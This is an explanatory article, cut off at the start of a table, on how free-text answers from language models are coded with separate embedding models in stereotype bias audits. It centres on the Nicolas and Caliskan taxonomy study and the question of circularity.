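# Coding language model outputs with a separate embedding model in bias audits

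## What does it mean to code a language model's answers?

A bias audit tests whether a language model treats or describes social groups differently. In an audit of stereotypes, the auditor prompts the model to describe many groups, such as nurses, immigrants and women, and collects thousands of words and phrases as free text. These answers must be sorted into categories of content, such as friendliness, ability or health, before the groups can be compared. This sorting is called coding, and social scientists have long done it with open-ended survey answers.

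One way to code answers is to pass them through an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm then groups the lists. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) used an embedding model other than the models being audited, so that no model's own representations would help measure its own bias. Below, the audited model is the language model being examined, the encoder is the embedding model that helps sort its answers, and the social category is the group named in the prompt.

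### What an audit of descriptions counts

Some audits avoid coding by asking for numbers. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked language models for advice about a named person (what to offer for a bicycle, what starting salary to propose, how likely the person was to win a chess match) and varied only the name. They chose numeric outcomes because comparing qualitative answers requires subjective human assessment. With 42 prompts, 40 names and 100 repetitions, they collected 168,000 responses, 99.96% of which converted directly into numbers. However, a lower salary offer for one name reveals a disparity but not the belief about the group that goes with it, which is what an audit of stereotypes studies.

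Once the answers have codes, the auditor can compute two quantities for each group. Prevalence is how often a group's descriptions concern a given dimension, and direction is whether they place the group high or low on it. The standard example comes from research on people. In *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022) asked 402 American online workers to write down three characteristics for each of six social groups, drawn from a list of 87, and then to rate the same groups on five-point scales. The two main dimensions in this field are warmth, which covers friendliness and moral character, and competence, which covers ability and assertiveness. Nurses and doctors were rated similarly high on both, but in their own words participants wrote more about the warmth of nurses and the competence of doctors, a difference an auditor would miss by looking only at the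 ratings.

An answer scores 1 for a dimension if it concerns that dimension and 0 if it does not, and the average of these scores is the dimension's prevalence. Answers that concern the dimension also get a direction, +1 for the high end and −1 for the low end, and the rest are treated as missing for direction. Suppose a model describes a group as "smart", "assertive" and "warm". Competence then has a prevalence of two thirds and warmth has a prevalence of one third, and both have an average direction of +1. If the model had answered "unassertive" instead of "assertive", the prevalence of competence would still be two thirds, but its average direction would be 0.

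Direction and prevalence are also largely separate in language models' answers. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024), which calls prevalence "representativeness", found that direction explained only about 5% of the variation in the prevalence of warmth in ChatGPT's answers, and about 6% for competence. Engineers and musicians, for instance, had nearly the same competence direction (a gap of 0.07 standard deviations), but competence words were clearly more common for engineers (a gap of 1.36). The paper's comparison of men and women is a weaker example of a difference in prevalence alone. Warmth was more prevalent for women, but the gap in direction was also large and only just missed statistical significance.

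### Four ways to code

Human coders can read each answer and assign it to a category. They understand context, but they are expensive and their codes reflect the researcher's instructions. The ChatGPT audit used 1,366 terms for its 87 social categories and requested 50 characteristics for each term, for a total of up to 68,300 answers.

Dictionary coding uses validated word lists instead of a reader. If "friendly" is on the sociability list, the answer "smart and friendly" counts as sociability content, and it can also count as ability content. The lists also record which end of the dimension a word belongs to, so coding with them captures direction as well as prevalence. In the first of the human studies by Nicolas and colleagues, such dictionaries covered 86.4% of the responses. Their weakness is that a word is either on the list or not, regardless of how closely it relates to the dimension.

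Clustering lets researchers code answers without a preset list of categories. An encoder turns each answer into numbers, an algorithm groups answers with similar numbers, and the researchers then read the groups and name them. This can produce categories that nobody had predicted from theory.

A language model can also act as judge. The auditor gives it an answer and definitions of the categories, and asks which category fits. The judge can handle whole sentences and phrases like "not especially clever", which naive word matching would code as high ability. But its codes may change with the wording of the instructions, as human coders' do, and if the judge is the audited model itself, the audit risks being circular.

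The choice among these methods changes the results. When Nicolas and colleagues coded the same set of human answers in two ways, morality was the most frequent dimension by dictionary and sociability the most frequent by clustering. They also had participants sort their own answers, which is the human counterpart of letting a model judge its own output. Morality ranked last of the six dimensions participants could choose from, but third of those six when the researchers measured similarity with embeddings. Part of that difference may come from the format, since participants had to choose a single category for each answer.

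### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The simplest embeddings represent single words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used GloVe, a set of 2.2 million distinct words and symbols, each with its own list of 300 numbers. An algorithm derived the numbers from how often words occur near one another in 840 billion words of web text. "Liberal" and "democrat" have similar lists because both tend to appear near "government". Words that tend to appear near different words, such as "liberal" and "short", have dissimilar lists.

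A list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin of a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. Take an invented space of two dimensions with "friendly" at (3, 4), "sociable" at (4, 3) and "wealthy" at (4, −3). Each arrow has length 5. For "friendly" and "sociable" the cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, which means nearly the same direction in space. For "friendly" and "wealthy" it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, a right angle. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length, so moving "friendly" out to (6, 8) would change nothing.

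Nicolas and colleagues built a vector for each dimension of stereotypes by averaging the vectors of typical words from both of its ends, then compared answers with it. In their worked example, "religious" has a cosine of 0.82 with the dimension of political and religious beliefs, and "liberal" has 0.75, although the two words sit at opposite ends of that dimension. This kind of similarity score therefore reflects an answer's topic but is a poor guide to which end of the dimension it belongs to. "Friendly", which has nothing to do with politics or religion, still scores 0.59, so a cosine means little until it is compared with others from the same encoder.

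### How a sentence encoder learns

Answers are often phrases or sentences, and some encoders are built specifically for these. The most relevant here is SBERT, which Reimers and Gurevych introduced in *Sentence-BERT* (2019). It builds on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) but was not built to produce one good vector for a whole sentence. It can judge how similar two sentences are by reading them together, but finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs of the network, or about 65 hours. SBERT gives each sentence one reusable vector, which cuts the same search to about five seconds.

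To get that vector, SBERT averages BERT's output vectors over all the tokens in the sentence. Training then adjusts the network so that the averages become useful. The training data were about a million pairs of sentences, each with a human label: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. "A man plays a guitar" implies "a man plays an instrument", for example. Two copies of the network with identical weights process the two sentences and produce vectors $u$ and $v$. A small classifier then receives $u$, $v$ and the entry-by-entry difference $|u-v|$, and computes a probability for each label:

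$$o=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_t\,(u,v,|u-v|)\big)$$

Here $W_t$ is a table of weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When the classifier is wrong, training adjusts both $W_t$ and the network that produces the vectors. The classifier's only input is the sentences' vectors, so reducing its errors requires vectors that reflect how the sentences relate in meaning. After training, the classifier is no longer needed, and users compare the vectors directly by cosine.

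Reimers and Gurevych also describe two other training targets. One moves the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings towards a score that people have assigned to the pair. The other places an anchor sentence closer to a related sentence than to an unrelated one, by at least a fixed margin. With all three targets, the training examples determine which sentences the model treats as similar.

### Grouping the answers with k-means

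Clustering turns a cloud of vectors into a manageable number of groups. The most common algorithm, k-means, needs the analyst to fix the number of groups, k, in advance, and then runs as follows:

1. Place k provisional centres among the points, often at random.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

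For example, k-means can sort four answers at positions 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line into two groups (k = 2), with centres starting at 1 and 2. The answer at 1 is nearest the first centre, and the other three are nearest the second, which moves to their average, 7. The answer at 2 is now nearer the first centre, so it switches groups. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, no other answer switches, and the algorithm stops with the groups {1, 2} and {9, 10}. With real data, different starting centres can lead to different groups, so analysts usually run the algorithm many times and keep the result whose points lie closest to their centres. K-means normally uses straight-line distance, but if all vectors have length 1, cosine similarity ranks pairs in the same order.

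People have to choose the number of clusters and label them. Nicolas and colleagues chose 40 clusters after consulting several statistical indices. Two of them then read the words nearest to each centre, labelled the clusters independently and discussed the labels until they agreed. They could not label two of the clusters, partly because the encoder had grouped "broke" with "break" and "open" as words for physical events, whereas a participant who calls a person "broke" means that the person has no money.

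### Three things called "the model's own embeddings"

When an auditor proposes to code answers with the audited model's own embeddings, the phrase can refer to any of three objects.

Every language model has a table of input word vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. The model looks up these vectors before it does anything else, and the vector for "broke" is the same in every sentence.

Hidden states are the vectors that the model computes from those inputs, layer by layer. They change with context, so "broke" gets different hidden states in a sentence about a window and in one about a student's bank account. The model produces its answers from these states, so they are its internal representations in the full sense. To use them for coding, the analyst must pick a layer and combine the vectors of many tokens into one, and a crude combination works badly. On seven sets of sentence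 pairs with human similarity scores, Reimers and Gurevych found that averaging BERT's raw output vectors gave a mean correlation of 0.55 with the human scores. Averaging plain GloVe word vectors gave 0.61, and SBERT reached 0.75. BERT is not a modern chat model, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's hidden states are suitable for coding answers just because the model writes well.

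An embedding product is a separate model from the chat model. Companies that sell access to a chat model often sell an embedding model too, and the two may share training data or be built from the same earlier model. However, the embedding model did not produce the answers, and its vectors are not the states from which the chat model produced them. When the chat model is closed, an outside auditor may be able to get only the embedding model's vectors, because getting the chat model's input vectors or hidden states requires access to its internals.

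### Auditing vectors and auditing text

Embeddings can also be the thing that an audit examines. The best-known example is the word embedding association test of Caliskan and colleagues, modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people pair words. It takes two sets of target words, say male and female first names, and two sets of attribute words, say career and family. For each name $w$ it computes the mean cosine with the career words $A$ minus the mean cosine with the family words $B$:

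$$s(w,A,B)=\mathrm{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\mathrm{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the male names' average score minus the female names' average score, divided by the standard deviation across all the names. In GloVe it was 1.81, close to the maximum of 2, with male names nearer to career and female names nearer to family. The test requires one fixed vector per word. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes how Kurita and colleagues adapted it to vectors that vary with context by placing the words in template sentences.

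Such a test produces no answers to code, because its findings are the cosines themselves. An audit of what a model writes instead uses the text as evidence, since that is what users receive. Salinas and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from associations inside a model about, for instance, the negotiating advice it will give.

In their study of direction and prevalence, Nicolas and Caliskan ran both kinds of audit. They prompted ChatGPT for characteristics of each social category. SBERT does not generate text, so they took the 50 words whose embeddings were closest to the category's from a list of 27,075, after removing near-synonyms. They then coded both sets of words with the same dictionaries. For ChatGPT, warmth was more prevalent in the associations with Hispanic surnames than with Asian ones (0.36 against 0.21). For SBERT the order was reversed (0.08 against 0.12), though the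 difference was not statistically significant. The two models differ in their training data as well as in how the researchers drew words from them, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. This study audited SBERT for its own stereotypes, whereas the taxonomy study used it as the encoder.

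## How did the study that made the argument code its responses?

The taxonomy study applied SBERT only after three language models had described 87 social categories, including nurses, Catholics, immigrants, hipsters and the unemployed. Each category had about 16 terms on average. For example, "wealthy" and "millionaire" both stood for rich people. Nicolas and Caliskan used the same 1,366 terms in their study of direction and prevalence.

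### Collecting the answers

The study prompted the model to "List 50 characteristics that you believe most Americans would think describe" the group, using one word for each. Psychologists often ask people about "most Americans" because respondents will then report a stereotype they would not admit to holding. The wording may also suit language models, whose associations come from many people's writing rather than one person's opinions.

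The three models were ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B. The first two were chatbots. For Llama 3, the researchers used the base model, which continues a text and has not been trained as a chatbot, so they reworded the prompt as a sentence to complete. They wanted answers less affected by the safeguards that companies add in chatbot training. This choice may have affected the results, because all three models described groups more positively than people do, but Llama 3 did so less than the other two.

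The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 where possible. At that setting a model gives nearly the same list every time, so the variety in the data comes from the different terms for each category, not from repeated runs.

Models often listed fewer than 50 characteristics, and they listed none for some terms that they described as uncommon in American society. The researchers deleted warnings about bias and repeated words within a list. For the category "Black", ChatGPT returned only warnings, so the ChatGPT analysis covers 86 categories. This omission is probably not random, since a chatbot is most likely to refuse where its developers expect harmful stereotypes.

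Asking for 50 characteristics also affects what an auditor finds. Sociability made up 7.8% of the first answers in the lists and 17.5% of the fiftieth, while ability and status were more common near the top. People's lists follow the same pattern. Nicolas and Caliskan judged most of these shifts too small to change the ranking of the dimensions, except the one for sociability, which would look less prevalent in an audit that asked for five words.

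### From 5,871 answers to 59 clusters

The researchers first made plurals singular, changed capital letters to lowercase and replaced dashes with spaces, so that "Hard-working" and "hard working" would count as one answer. Each model could return up to 68,300 words, but the lists overlapped heavily, leaving only 5,871 unique responses, which SBERT turned into embeddings. Because the clustering used unique responses, a word that the models applied to dozens of groups had no more influence on the clusters than a word they used once.

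The study then computed a table of cosine similarities between every pair of responses, about 17 million pairs. "Fit" and "healthy", for instance, scored higher than "fit" and "black hair". It ran k-means on this table instead of on SBERT's vectors. K-means ordinarily treats each row of such a table as a response's position, so it groups two responses when they resemble the same other responses. A response's cluster can therefore depend on which other responses are in the data.

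To choose the number of clusters, the researchers used NbClust, a software package that computes many measures of how well a grouping fits. They tried every number from 2 to 60. Two clusters scored best on six of the measures and 59 scored best on five, while every other number scored best on fewer. The researchers chose 59 to capture more diverse content.

This was a reasonable choice, since two clusters would have been too few for a taxonomy. But it was a choice about the level of detail, and the measures of fit did not settle it. The chosen number was also one below the largest that the researchers tried, so some of the five measures might have been best at a higher number if they had tested a wider range.

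The researchers then labelled each cluster from the responses nearest its centre, as Nicolas and colleagues had done with people's answers. Several clusters could share a label, and the 59 clusters reduced to 14 dimensions:

- sociability and morality (warmth)
- ability and assertiveness (competence)
- status, beliefs, emotion, appearance, health, occupation, family and geography
- membership of other social groups
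- deviance, meaning how unusual or normal a group seems ("weird", "average")

Every response took the label of its cluster, which gave a first estimate of how prevalent each dimension was.

Two of the clusters grouped words by form rather than meaning, for example by collecting words that begin with "un". Such a cluster can put "unfriendly" next to "unintelligent", although one is about sociability and the other about ability. This is probably because SBERT averages over tokens, so a shared prefix can be a large part of the average when the text is a single word. Sentence encoders are trained on whole sentences, so single words are an unusual input for them.

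Another nine clusters mixed dimensions. Giving a mixed cluster one label miscodes some of its members, and the code no longer distinguishes the dimensions if the cluster gets two. Nicolas and colleagues, using a different encoder, also found mixed clusters in people's answers, so the problem is not limited to text from language models.

### Coding the same answers with dictionaries

The second coding matched the responses against word lists containing more than 15,700 terms, without using embeddings. To build the lists, researchers had started with words that theories of stereotyping treat as typical of each dimension, then expanded them automatically with WordNet, a database that links English words that are synonyms or otherwise related in meaning. A response that matched none of the lists counted as "No match".

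Besides prevalence and direction, the dictionaries record valence, which is how positive or negative a word is, on a scale from −1 to 1. Direction and valence often agree, but not always. For example, "confident" and "aggressive" are both high in assertiveness, but only "confident" is positive. Valence is also useful for dimensions such as appearance, which have no obvious high and low end.

The researchers averaged the scores across all responses to each term, so that each term became one observation. Their statistical models also accounted for each term's category, because "wealthy" and "millionaire" are not independent evidence about rich people.

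Coverage is the share of responses that match at least one list. It was 93.5%, 94.3% and 88.4% for the three models, but the lists for warmth and competence alone covered about 54% to 63%. An audit limited to those two dimensions would have missed more than a third of the responses. The share covered by warmth and competence depends on the groups, though. *As warm as competent, really?*, a study of people's stereotypes in the context of autism, used the same dictionaries and found that 70.23% of 1,589 characteristics fell under one of the two.

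High coverage is limited evidence for the taxonomy. Adding a dimension can only raise coverage, so 14 dimensions were certain to cover at least as much as two. A match also shows only that a word is on a list, and the list may include the word for a different meaning than it has in the response.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with words that match no dictionary entry. The taxonomy study left them uncoded and used them to calculate coverage. *Spontaneous stereotypes*, an Italian study that coded 821 words from 204 participants, translated the answers into English for the dictionaries and then coded the unmatched words by hand. It coded "mafia", for instance, as low morality. Independent codings of these words agreed closely (a correlation of 0.90). Hand coding can capture words with a local meaning, but it reintroduces the reliance on researchers' judgement that dictionaries are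 supposed to reduce.

Nicolas and Caliskan described the dictionaries as independent of the clustering, and they found only minimal differences between the two sets of results. The agreement is informative because WordNet and SBERT relate words in very different ways. But the categories were not independent. Nicolas and two colleagues had published the dictionaries in 2021, so names for the dimensions already existed when the researchers labelled the new clusters.

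The researchers also asked each model to rate, from 1 to 5, how American society views each group. They called this rating the model's "internal" valence, but it is also a prompted answer, not a measurement of the model's internal representations. They tried to predict the ratings from the dictionary codes, first using only the overall valence of the descriptions and then adding the scores for all the dimensions.

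| Model | Variation in ratings explained by overall valence | With all dimensions added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.0% | 52.6% |
| Mixtral | 27.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 | 28.9% | 34.3% |

The small gain for Llama 3 is hard to interpret because the descriptions and ratings came from different models. The base model often failed to return a rating, so the researchers used ratings from the chatbot version. Ratings by people provide a check independent of the models. Overall valence in ChatGPT's descriptions explained 55.3% of the variation in how people rated the groups, and adding the prevalence of each dimension raised this to 62.0%.

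SBERT helped determine the taxonomy's dimensions and produced one of the two estimates of their prevalence. Coverage, direction, valence and the predictions came from the dictionaries. Any argument for using SBERT instead of the audited models' own embeddings therefore applies directly only to the clustering.

### Why SBERT?

The 2024 preprint gave four reasons for choosing SBERT:

1. Its vectors have fewer entries than those inside the audited models, which makes them more suitable for clustering.
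2. It is openly available, unlike ChatGPT's embeddings.
3. Earlier cluster analyses of how people perceive others had shown it to be valid.
4. It is a different model from the ones under audit, so the coding is independent of their internal representations.

Vector length matters for a practical reason. When vectors are very long, distances between points tend to become more alike, which makes groups harder to find. This would favour any compact encoder, including one made by the same company as the audited model.

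Open availability matters for ChatGPT, because outsiders cannot inspect its internal representations. It does not explain the choice for Mixtral and Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download. The study could have used those two models' own representations instead.

The preprint's claim of earlier validation is weaker than it sounds. It cited two works, a study of impressions of face photographs and the 2022 study of people's stereotypes by Nicolas and colleagues. The 2022 article names four embedding models, but not SBERT, and its clusters came from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. It therefore supports clustering descriptions of people by their embeddings in general, but it did not test SBERT.

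Only the argument from independence concerns bias. The preprint describes using a different model as "avoiding potential 'double dipping' on a model's bias". A biased model could affect the result twice, once when it produces the answers and again when it groups them by similarity. The preprint presented this as a risk and did not report it happening.

The paper immediately adds the caveat that the cluster analysis used only the responses, without the categories that the models were describing, so it captured the "semantic structure of the responses, not biases based on the category-response association". The input included the answer "caring", for example, but not whether a model had said it of nurses or of bankers. This limits the preceding argument, because clustering answers without their groups cannot measure a stereotype, whichever encoder is used.

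### A method first used on people

Nicolas and Caliskan took most of their procedure from the 2022 paper, in which Nicolas and colleagues coded free-text stereotypes written by people. The table compares the first of that paper's four main studies with the taxonomy study.

| | People's answers (2022) | Language models' answers (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | 400 American online workers | ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral, Llama 3 |
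| Social groups | 43 | 87 |
| Characteristics requested per group or term | 6 | 50 |
| Encoder for the clustering | Universal Sentence Encoder | SBERT |
| Answers in the clustering | words given at least five times | all 5,871 unique responses |
| Clusters | 40 | 59 |
| Dictionary coverage | 86.4% | 88.4% to 94.3% |

The human study's minimum of five mentions removed the most idiosyncratic answers and made the clusters easier to interpret, but the clusters then covered only about 74% of what participants had written. The taxonomy study had no minimum, so rare words influenced its clusters.

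The instructions were also similar. Nicolas and colleagues told participants that their answers were anonymous and that they need not believe the characteristics they listed. The larger set of 87 groups first appeared in the second human study, in which 250 participants gave one quick answer per group. This shared design let Nicolas and Caliskan compare the models with existing data from 797 people who described the same categories.

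When the participants were human, the encoder was always separate from them, because a person has no table of vectors for a researcher to use. Using a separate encoder became a choice only when the subjects were language models, which can supply both the answers and the vectors for coding them.

Using a separate embedding model did not remove every concern about bias. In later analyses, Nicolas and colleagues averaged results from several embedding models to reduce the influence of any bias specific to one model, and reported that this made little difference. The taxonomy study used only SBERT for its clusters.

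### The 2025 conference version

The study appeared in October 2025 under a new title, *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. Nicolas and Caliskan (2025) added ChatGPT 4.5 to the three earlier models and again found 14 dimensions using text embeddings and cluster analysis. The dimensions were the same as in people's stereotypes, although some differed in prevalence.

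The new version also tested whether a list of characteristics shows anything beyond how a model responds to one unusual request. The lists predicted how the models behaved in unrelated tasks, such as telling stories about members of the groups. This matters for any audit built on such lists, because few users ask a chatbot for 50 adjectives about a group.

Nicolas and Caliskan also added a comparison to address a limitation they had acknowledged in the preprint. The original prompts asked only what most Americans think, so it was unclear whether a model would answer differently if asked for its own view. They found that the two kinds of prompt led to highly overlapping taxonomies, although some dimensions appeared more often with one kind than with the other.

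## What is circular about coding a model's answers with its own representations?

Nicolas and Caliskan argued that a separate encoder keeps a model's bias from entering the result twice. Written out, that argument has four premises:

1. The audited model's answers and its embeddings come from the same learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. A bias that shapes which words the model uses for a group may also shape which words it treats as alike.
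3. Errors in the coding then depend on the bias that the audit is trying to measure.
4. A separate encoder breaks this link.

If the first three hold, own-model coding suffers from shared-representation circularity, meaning that the auditor measures a model's bias using representations that share that bias because they come from the same model. Similarly, someone who cuts planks using a stretched tape measure won't find the error by checking them with the same tape.

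### Do answers and embeddings share a source?

Whether the coding is circular depends on which embeddings the auditor uses. The audited model's hidden states are the clearest case of its own representations. Its table of input word vectors is a weaker case, since it is only the first step towards an answer. A company's embedding product does not count as the chat model's own representations, although the two may be related. An auditor who asks the audited model to code its own answers uses the same parameters to produce the answers and to code them.

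A bias may differ in strength between a model's answers and its embeddings, even when the same parameters produce both. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared four of the company's models before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, which rewards a model for preferred responses. After this stage, ratings of harmful gender stereotypes across 19 selected tasks were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. The study did not measure whether the models' internal word similarities changed to the same degree. If those changed less, a model could give fairly even-handed answers while its embeddings kept older associations. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Morehouse and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 encodes biases that do not strongly affect its behaviour in tasks such as evaluating cover letters.

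### Do biased word choices imply biased similarities?

A stereotype links a group to a word, such as nurses to "caring", while coding with embeddings relies on links between words. The circularity argument therefore holds only if bias in the first kind of link carries over to the second.

This could plausibly happen because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear. If writers mostly call men "assertive" and women "bossy", the two words will tend to appear near different names and pronouns, which pushes their vectors apart. But both words also appear in sentences about managers and meetings, which pulls their vectors together. Which effect is stronger has to be tested for each pair of words and each model.

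This route complicates the argument, because the more strongly a model has learned the gendered use of the two words, the further apart it should place them. An auditor who codes with that model's embeddings would then be more likely to notice that the model describes men and women differently, so coding with a biased model's own embeddings does not necessarily hide its bias.

### A worked example

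Suppose an auditor collects 50 one-word answers about each of two groups. The model describes group A as "assertive" 40 times and "bossy" 10 times, and group B as "assertive" 10 times and "bossy" 40 times.

| What the encoder does | Group A, coded with "assertive" | Group B, coded with "assertive" | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the two words | 100% | 100% | none |
| Separates the two words | 80% | 20% | 60 percentage points |

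The answers are identical in both rows. An encoder that merges the words hides a clear difference between a compliment and a criticism.

Real answers contain many words and phrases, so an encoder may merge some and separate others. Let $f$ be the share of "bossy"-type answers that it puts in the "assertive" cluster. The share of answers in that cluster is then $0.8+0.2f$ for group A and $0.2+0.8f$ for group B, and the difference is

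$$(0.8+0.2f)-(0.2+0.8f)=0.6\,(1-f).$$

When the encoder misplaces half of these answers, the reported difference falls from 60 points to 30.

The opposite error occurs when an encoder separates words that mean nearly the same thing. If "hard-working" replaced "assertive" and "diligent" replaced "bossy", with the same counts, an encoder that merged the two new words would correctly show no difference. An encoder that separated them would show 80% against 20%, and the auditor might mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in content.

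Coding a model's answers with its own embeddings can hide bias if the model treats a flattering word and an unflattering one as interchangeable. It can also inflate bias if the model uses different synonyms for different groups and its embeddings keep those synonyms apart. The phrase "double dipping" suggests only the second effect, since it implies that bias is counted twice.

Whether merging is a mistake also depends on what the auditor wants to know. "Assertive" and "bossy" both concern assertiveness, so merging them is correct if the only question is how often the model brings up that topic. The auditor then needs another score, such as valence, to capture the difference between the words. If "assertive" counts as +1 and "bossy" as −1, group A averages +0.6 and group B −0.6. An auditor who reports only the clusters would miss this difference between the groups, whichever encoder produced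 the clusters.

### When coding errors depend on the bias

Coding a model's answers with its own representations is circular, but this harms a bias audit only if it causes errors that distort the comparison between groups. The codes can be accurate even though they come from the same model as the answers.

The taxonomy study limited how this could happen by leaving the social categories out of the clustering. "Assertive" had the same vector and the same cluster whether the model had used it for lawyers or for teachers. Coding errors could therefore affect groups differently only because the groups received different words. Coding the answers with the model's own representations would cause a problem only if the model misplaced words that it also gave mostly to one group.

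This limit is weaker for longer answers. "She is assertive" and "He is assertive" are different texts, and an encoder may represent them differently because of the pronoun. A language model judge that is given the prompt can introduce even more error, because it can code the same word differently for different groups. Suppose a model describes both groups as "assertive" 30 times and "direct" 20 times. If the judge codes "direct" as assertive for group A but as bossy for group B, it will code 100% of the answers about group A as assertive and 60% of those about group B, even though the answers are the same.

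An auditor can test for such errors by having people code a sample of answers without knowing which group each one describes, then comparing how often the encoder makes mistakes for each group. If the mistakes are rare, or equally frequent across groups for equivalent answers, shared parameters do little harm. If they are more frequent for one group, that is a problem whether or not the encoder shares parameters with the model.

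A separate encoder breaks the link through shared parameters, although it may have learned from much of the same text as the audited model. It can still merge "assertive" and "bossy". The circularity argument gives a reason to expect a separate encoder's errors to be less closely tied to the audited model's bias, but not to expect the encoder to be more accurate.

### Two meanings of double dipping

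In statistics, "double dipping" usually has a different meaning, which *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defined as "the use of the same dataset for selection and selective analysis". Brain scans produce far more measurements than researchers can examine in detail, so researchers select a few. Measurements that look large partly by chance are more likely to be selected, so a test on the same data overstates the evidence for an effect.

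A simulation on a web page of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows the effect. The researchers selected a brain region because it seemed to respond more in condition A than in condition D, then used the same data to compare A with condition B. The simulated data had no true difference between A and B, but the comparison was significant at p < 0.01, which should rarely happen by chance. The distortion disappeared when they used independent data to select the region.

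Dividing data into groups can have the same effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which a treatment does not change the firing of neurons overall. When the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, those with low activity appear to fire more in response. Some of those neurons were probably low only by chance when first measured, so their activity would have risen anyway.

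An audit of stereotypes can be circular in this way with any encoder, whether SBERT or the audited model itself. Suppose an auditor compares nurses and bankers on all 59 clusters, picks the clusters with the largest differences and tests those on the same answers. Even if there were no real differences, about three of the 59 clusters would, on average, pass the usual 5% threshold.

| | Shared-representation circularity | Statistical double dipping |
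|---|---|---|
| What the auditor uses twice | the model | the data |
| Source of the error | a bias the model has learned | chance patterns in one sample |
| Effect of a separate encoder | may reduce the error | none |
| Effect of testing on fresh answers from the same model | none | can remove the error |

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, in which a seemingly new result only restates what researchers already knew. Shared-representation circularity differs from both because it comes from the model's bias, which is what the auditor wants to measure, not noise or an established finding. That bias can affect the measuring instrument as well as the answers.

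The taxonomy preprint used "double dipping" to mean coding a model's answers with that model's own representations. A reader who knows the term from statistics could wrongly conclude that using SBERT also protects against selecting and testing on the same data.

### When a model's own embeddings are the right choice

A critic of separate encoders can object that some questions are about the model's internal associations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama 3 treats "bossy" and "assertive" as near-synonyms. The researcher cannot answer this with SBERT's vectors, because they capture SBERT's associations. The researcher needs Llama 3's own vectors, and any social bias they reflect is a finding rather than contamination.

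Nicolas and Caliskan chose to analyse text instead of embeddings, so their case for SBERT applies to audits of what models write and is not an objection to research on what models represent.

A model's own hidden states might also better preserve the intended meaning of an answer such as "broke", since they reflect a prompt about people. But they also contain information about the social category. Identical answers about different groups would then have different vectors, so part of the distance between the groups' answers would come from the prompts instead of the answers.

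The objection holds for questions about a model's internal associations, but it does not make the model's own vectors safe to use for comparing outputs. A researcher can use those vectors to find out what the model treats as similar. Coding answers with them also requires showing that these similarities match the distinctions that matter to the people who read the answers.

### Coding Llama 3's answers in two ways

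Nicolas and Caliskan coded a model's answers with its own embeddings once, in a replication of their cluster analysis. They grouped Llama 3's responses with Llama 3 embeddings and again with SBERT embeddings, and both versions gave evidence for a taxonomy with the same dimensions.

This is the most direct evidence on the argument, and it is somewhat reassuring. Dimensions such as morality, ability and health might not have emerged from Llama 3's embeddings if those embeddings had been badly distorted or unsuitable for clustering. The list of dimensions does not seem to be an artefact of SBERT.

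But the comparison does not show that the two encoders would lead to the same conclusions about groups. Suppose one encoder puts "assertive" and "bossy" in the same cluster, the other puts them in separate clusters, and the researchers label all three clusters "assertiveness". Both encoders then support the same dimension, but only the second encoder's clusters show the difference between groups A and B.

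The labels are also a weak test because they predated both clusterings. The researchers did not report in the article itself how often the two encoders put the same pair of responses together, how much the prevalence of each dimension changed, or whether the Llama 3 embeddings were input vectors or hidden states. The comparison covers one model, the base model, which had no chatbot training that might have separated its answers from its internal associations.

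Since neither clustering used the social categories, the comparison could not have detected shared-representation circularity in a measurement of stereotypes. To detect it, researchers would need to attach the categories to both sets of codes, calculate the group differences under each, and check the disagreements against human codes to see which encoder was wrong, since SBERT can make mistakes too.

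### OpenAI's chatbots with an OpenAI judge

There is more evidence on models that judge text. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for stereotypes in the responses of six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o itself. They sent the same request under different user names, such as Ashley and Anthony, and gave GPT-4o pairs of responses. For each pair, GPT-4o had to decide whether it would be a harmful stereotype to give the first response to a woman and the second to a man, to do the reverse, or neither.

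The score is the rate of harmful stereotypes minus the rate of reverse ones. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. A quarter of random pairs will then match the stereotype by chance and a quarter will reverse it, so the score is zero. The subtraction also cancels the judge's false alarms if they are equally common in both directions.

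To check the judge, the researchers asked crowd workers to rate a sample of responses to public prompts. The sample for gender had 50 pairs. They also tested judges from other companies, which is directly relevant to the argument for a separate model. The table shows the correlation between each judge's ratings and the average human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The last three columns compare each group with white users.

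| Judge | Gender | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
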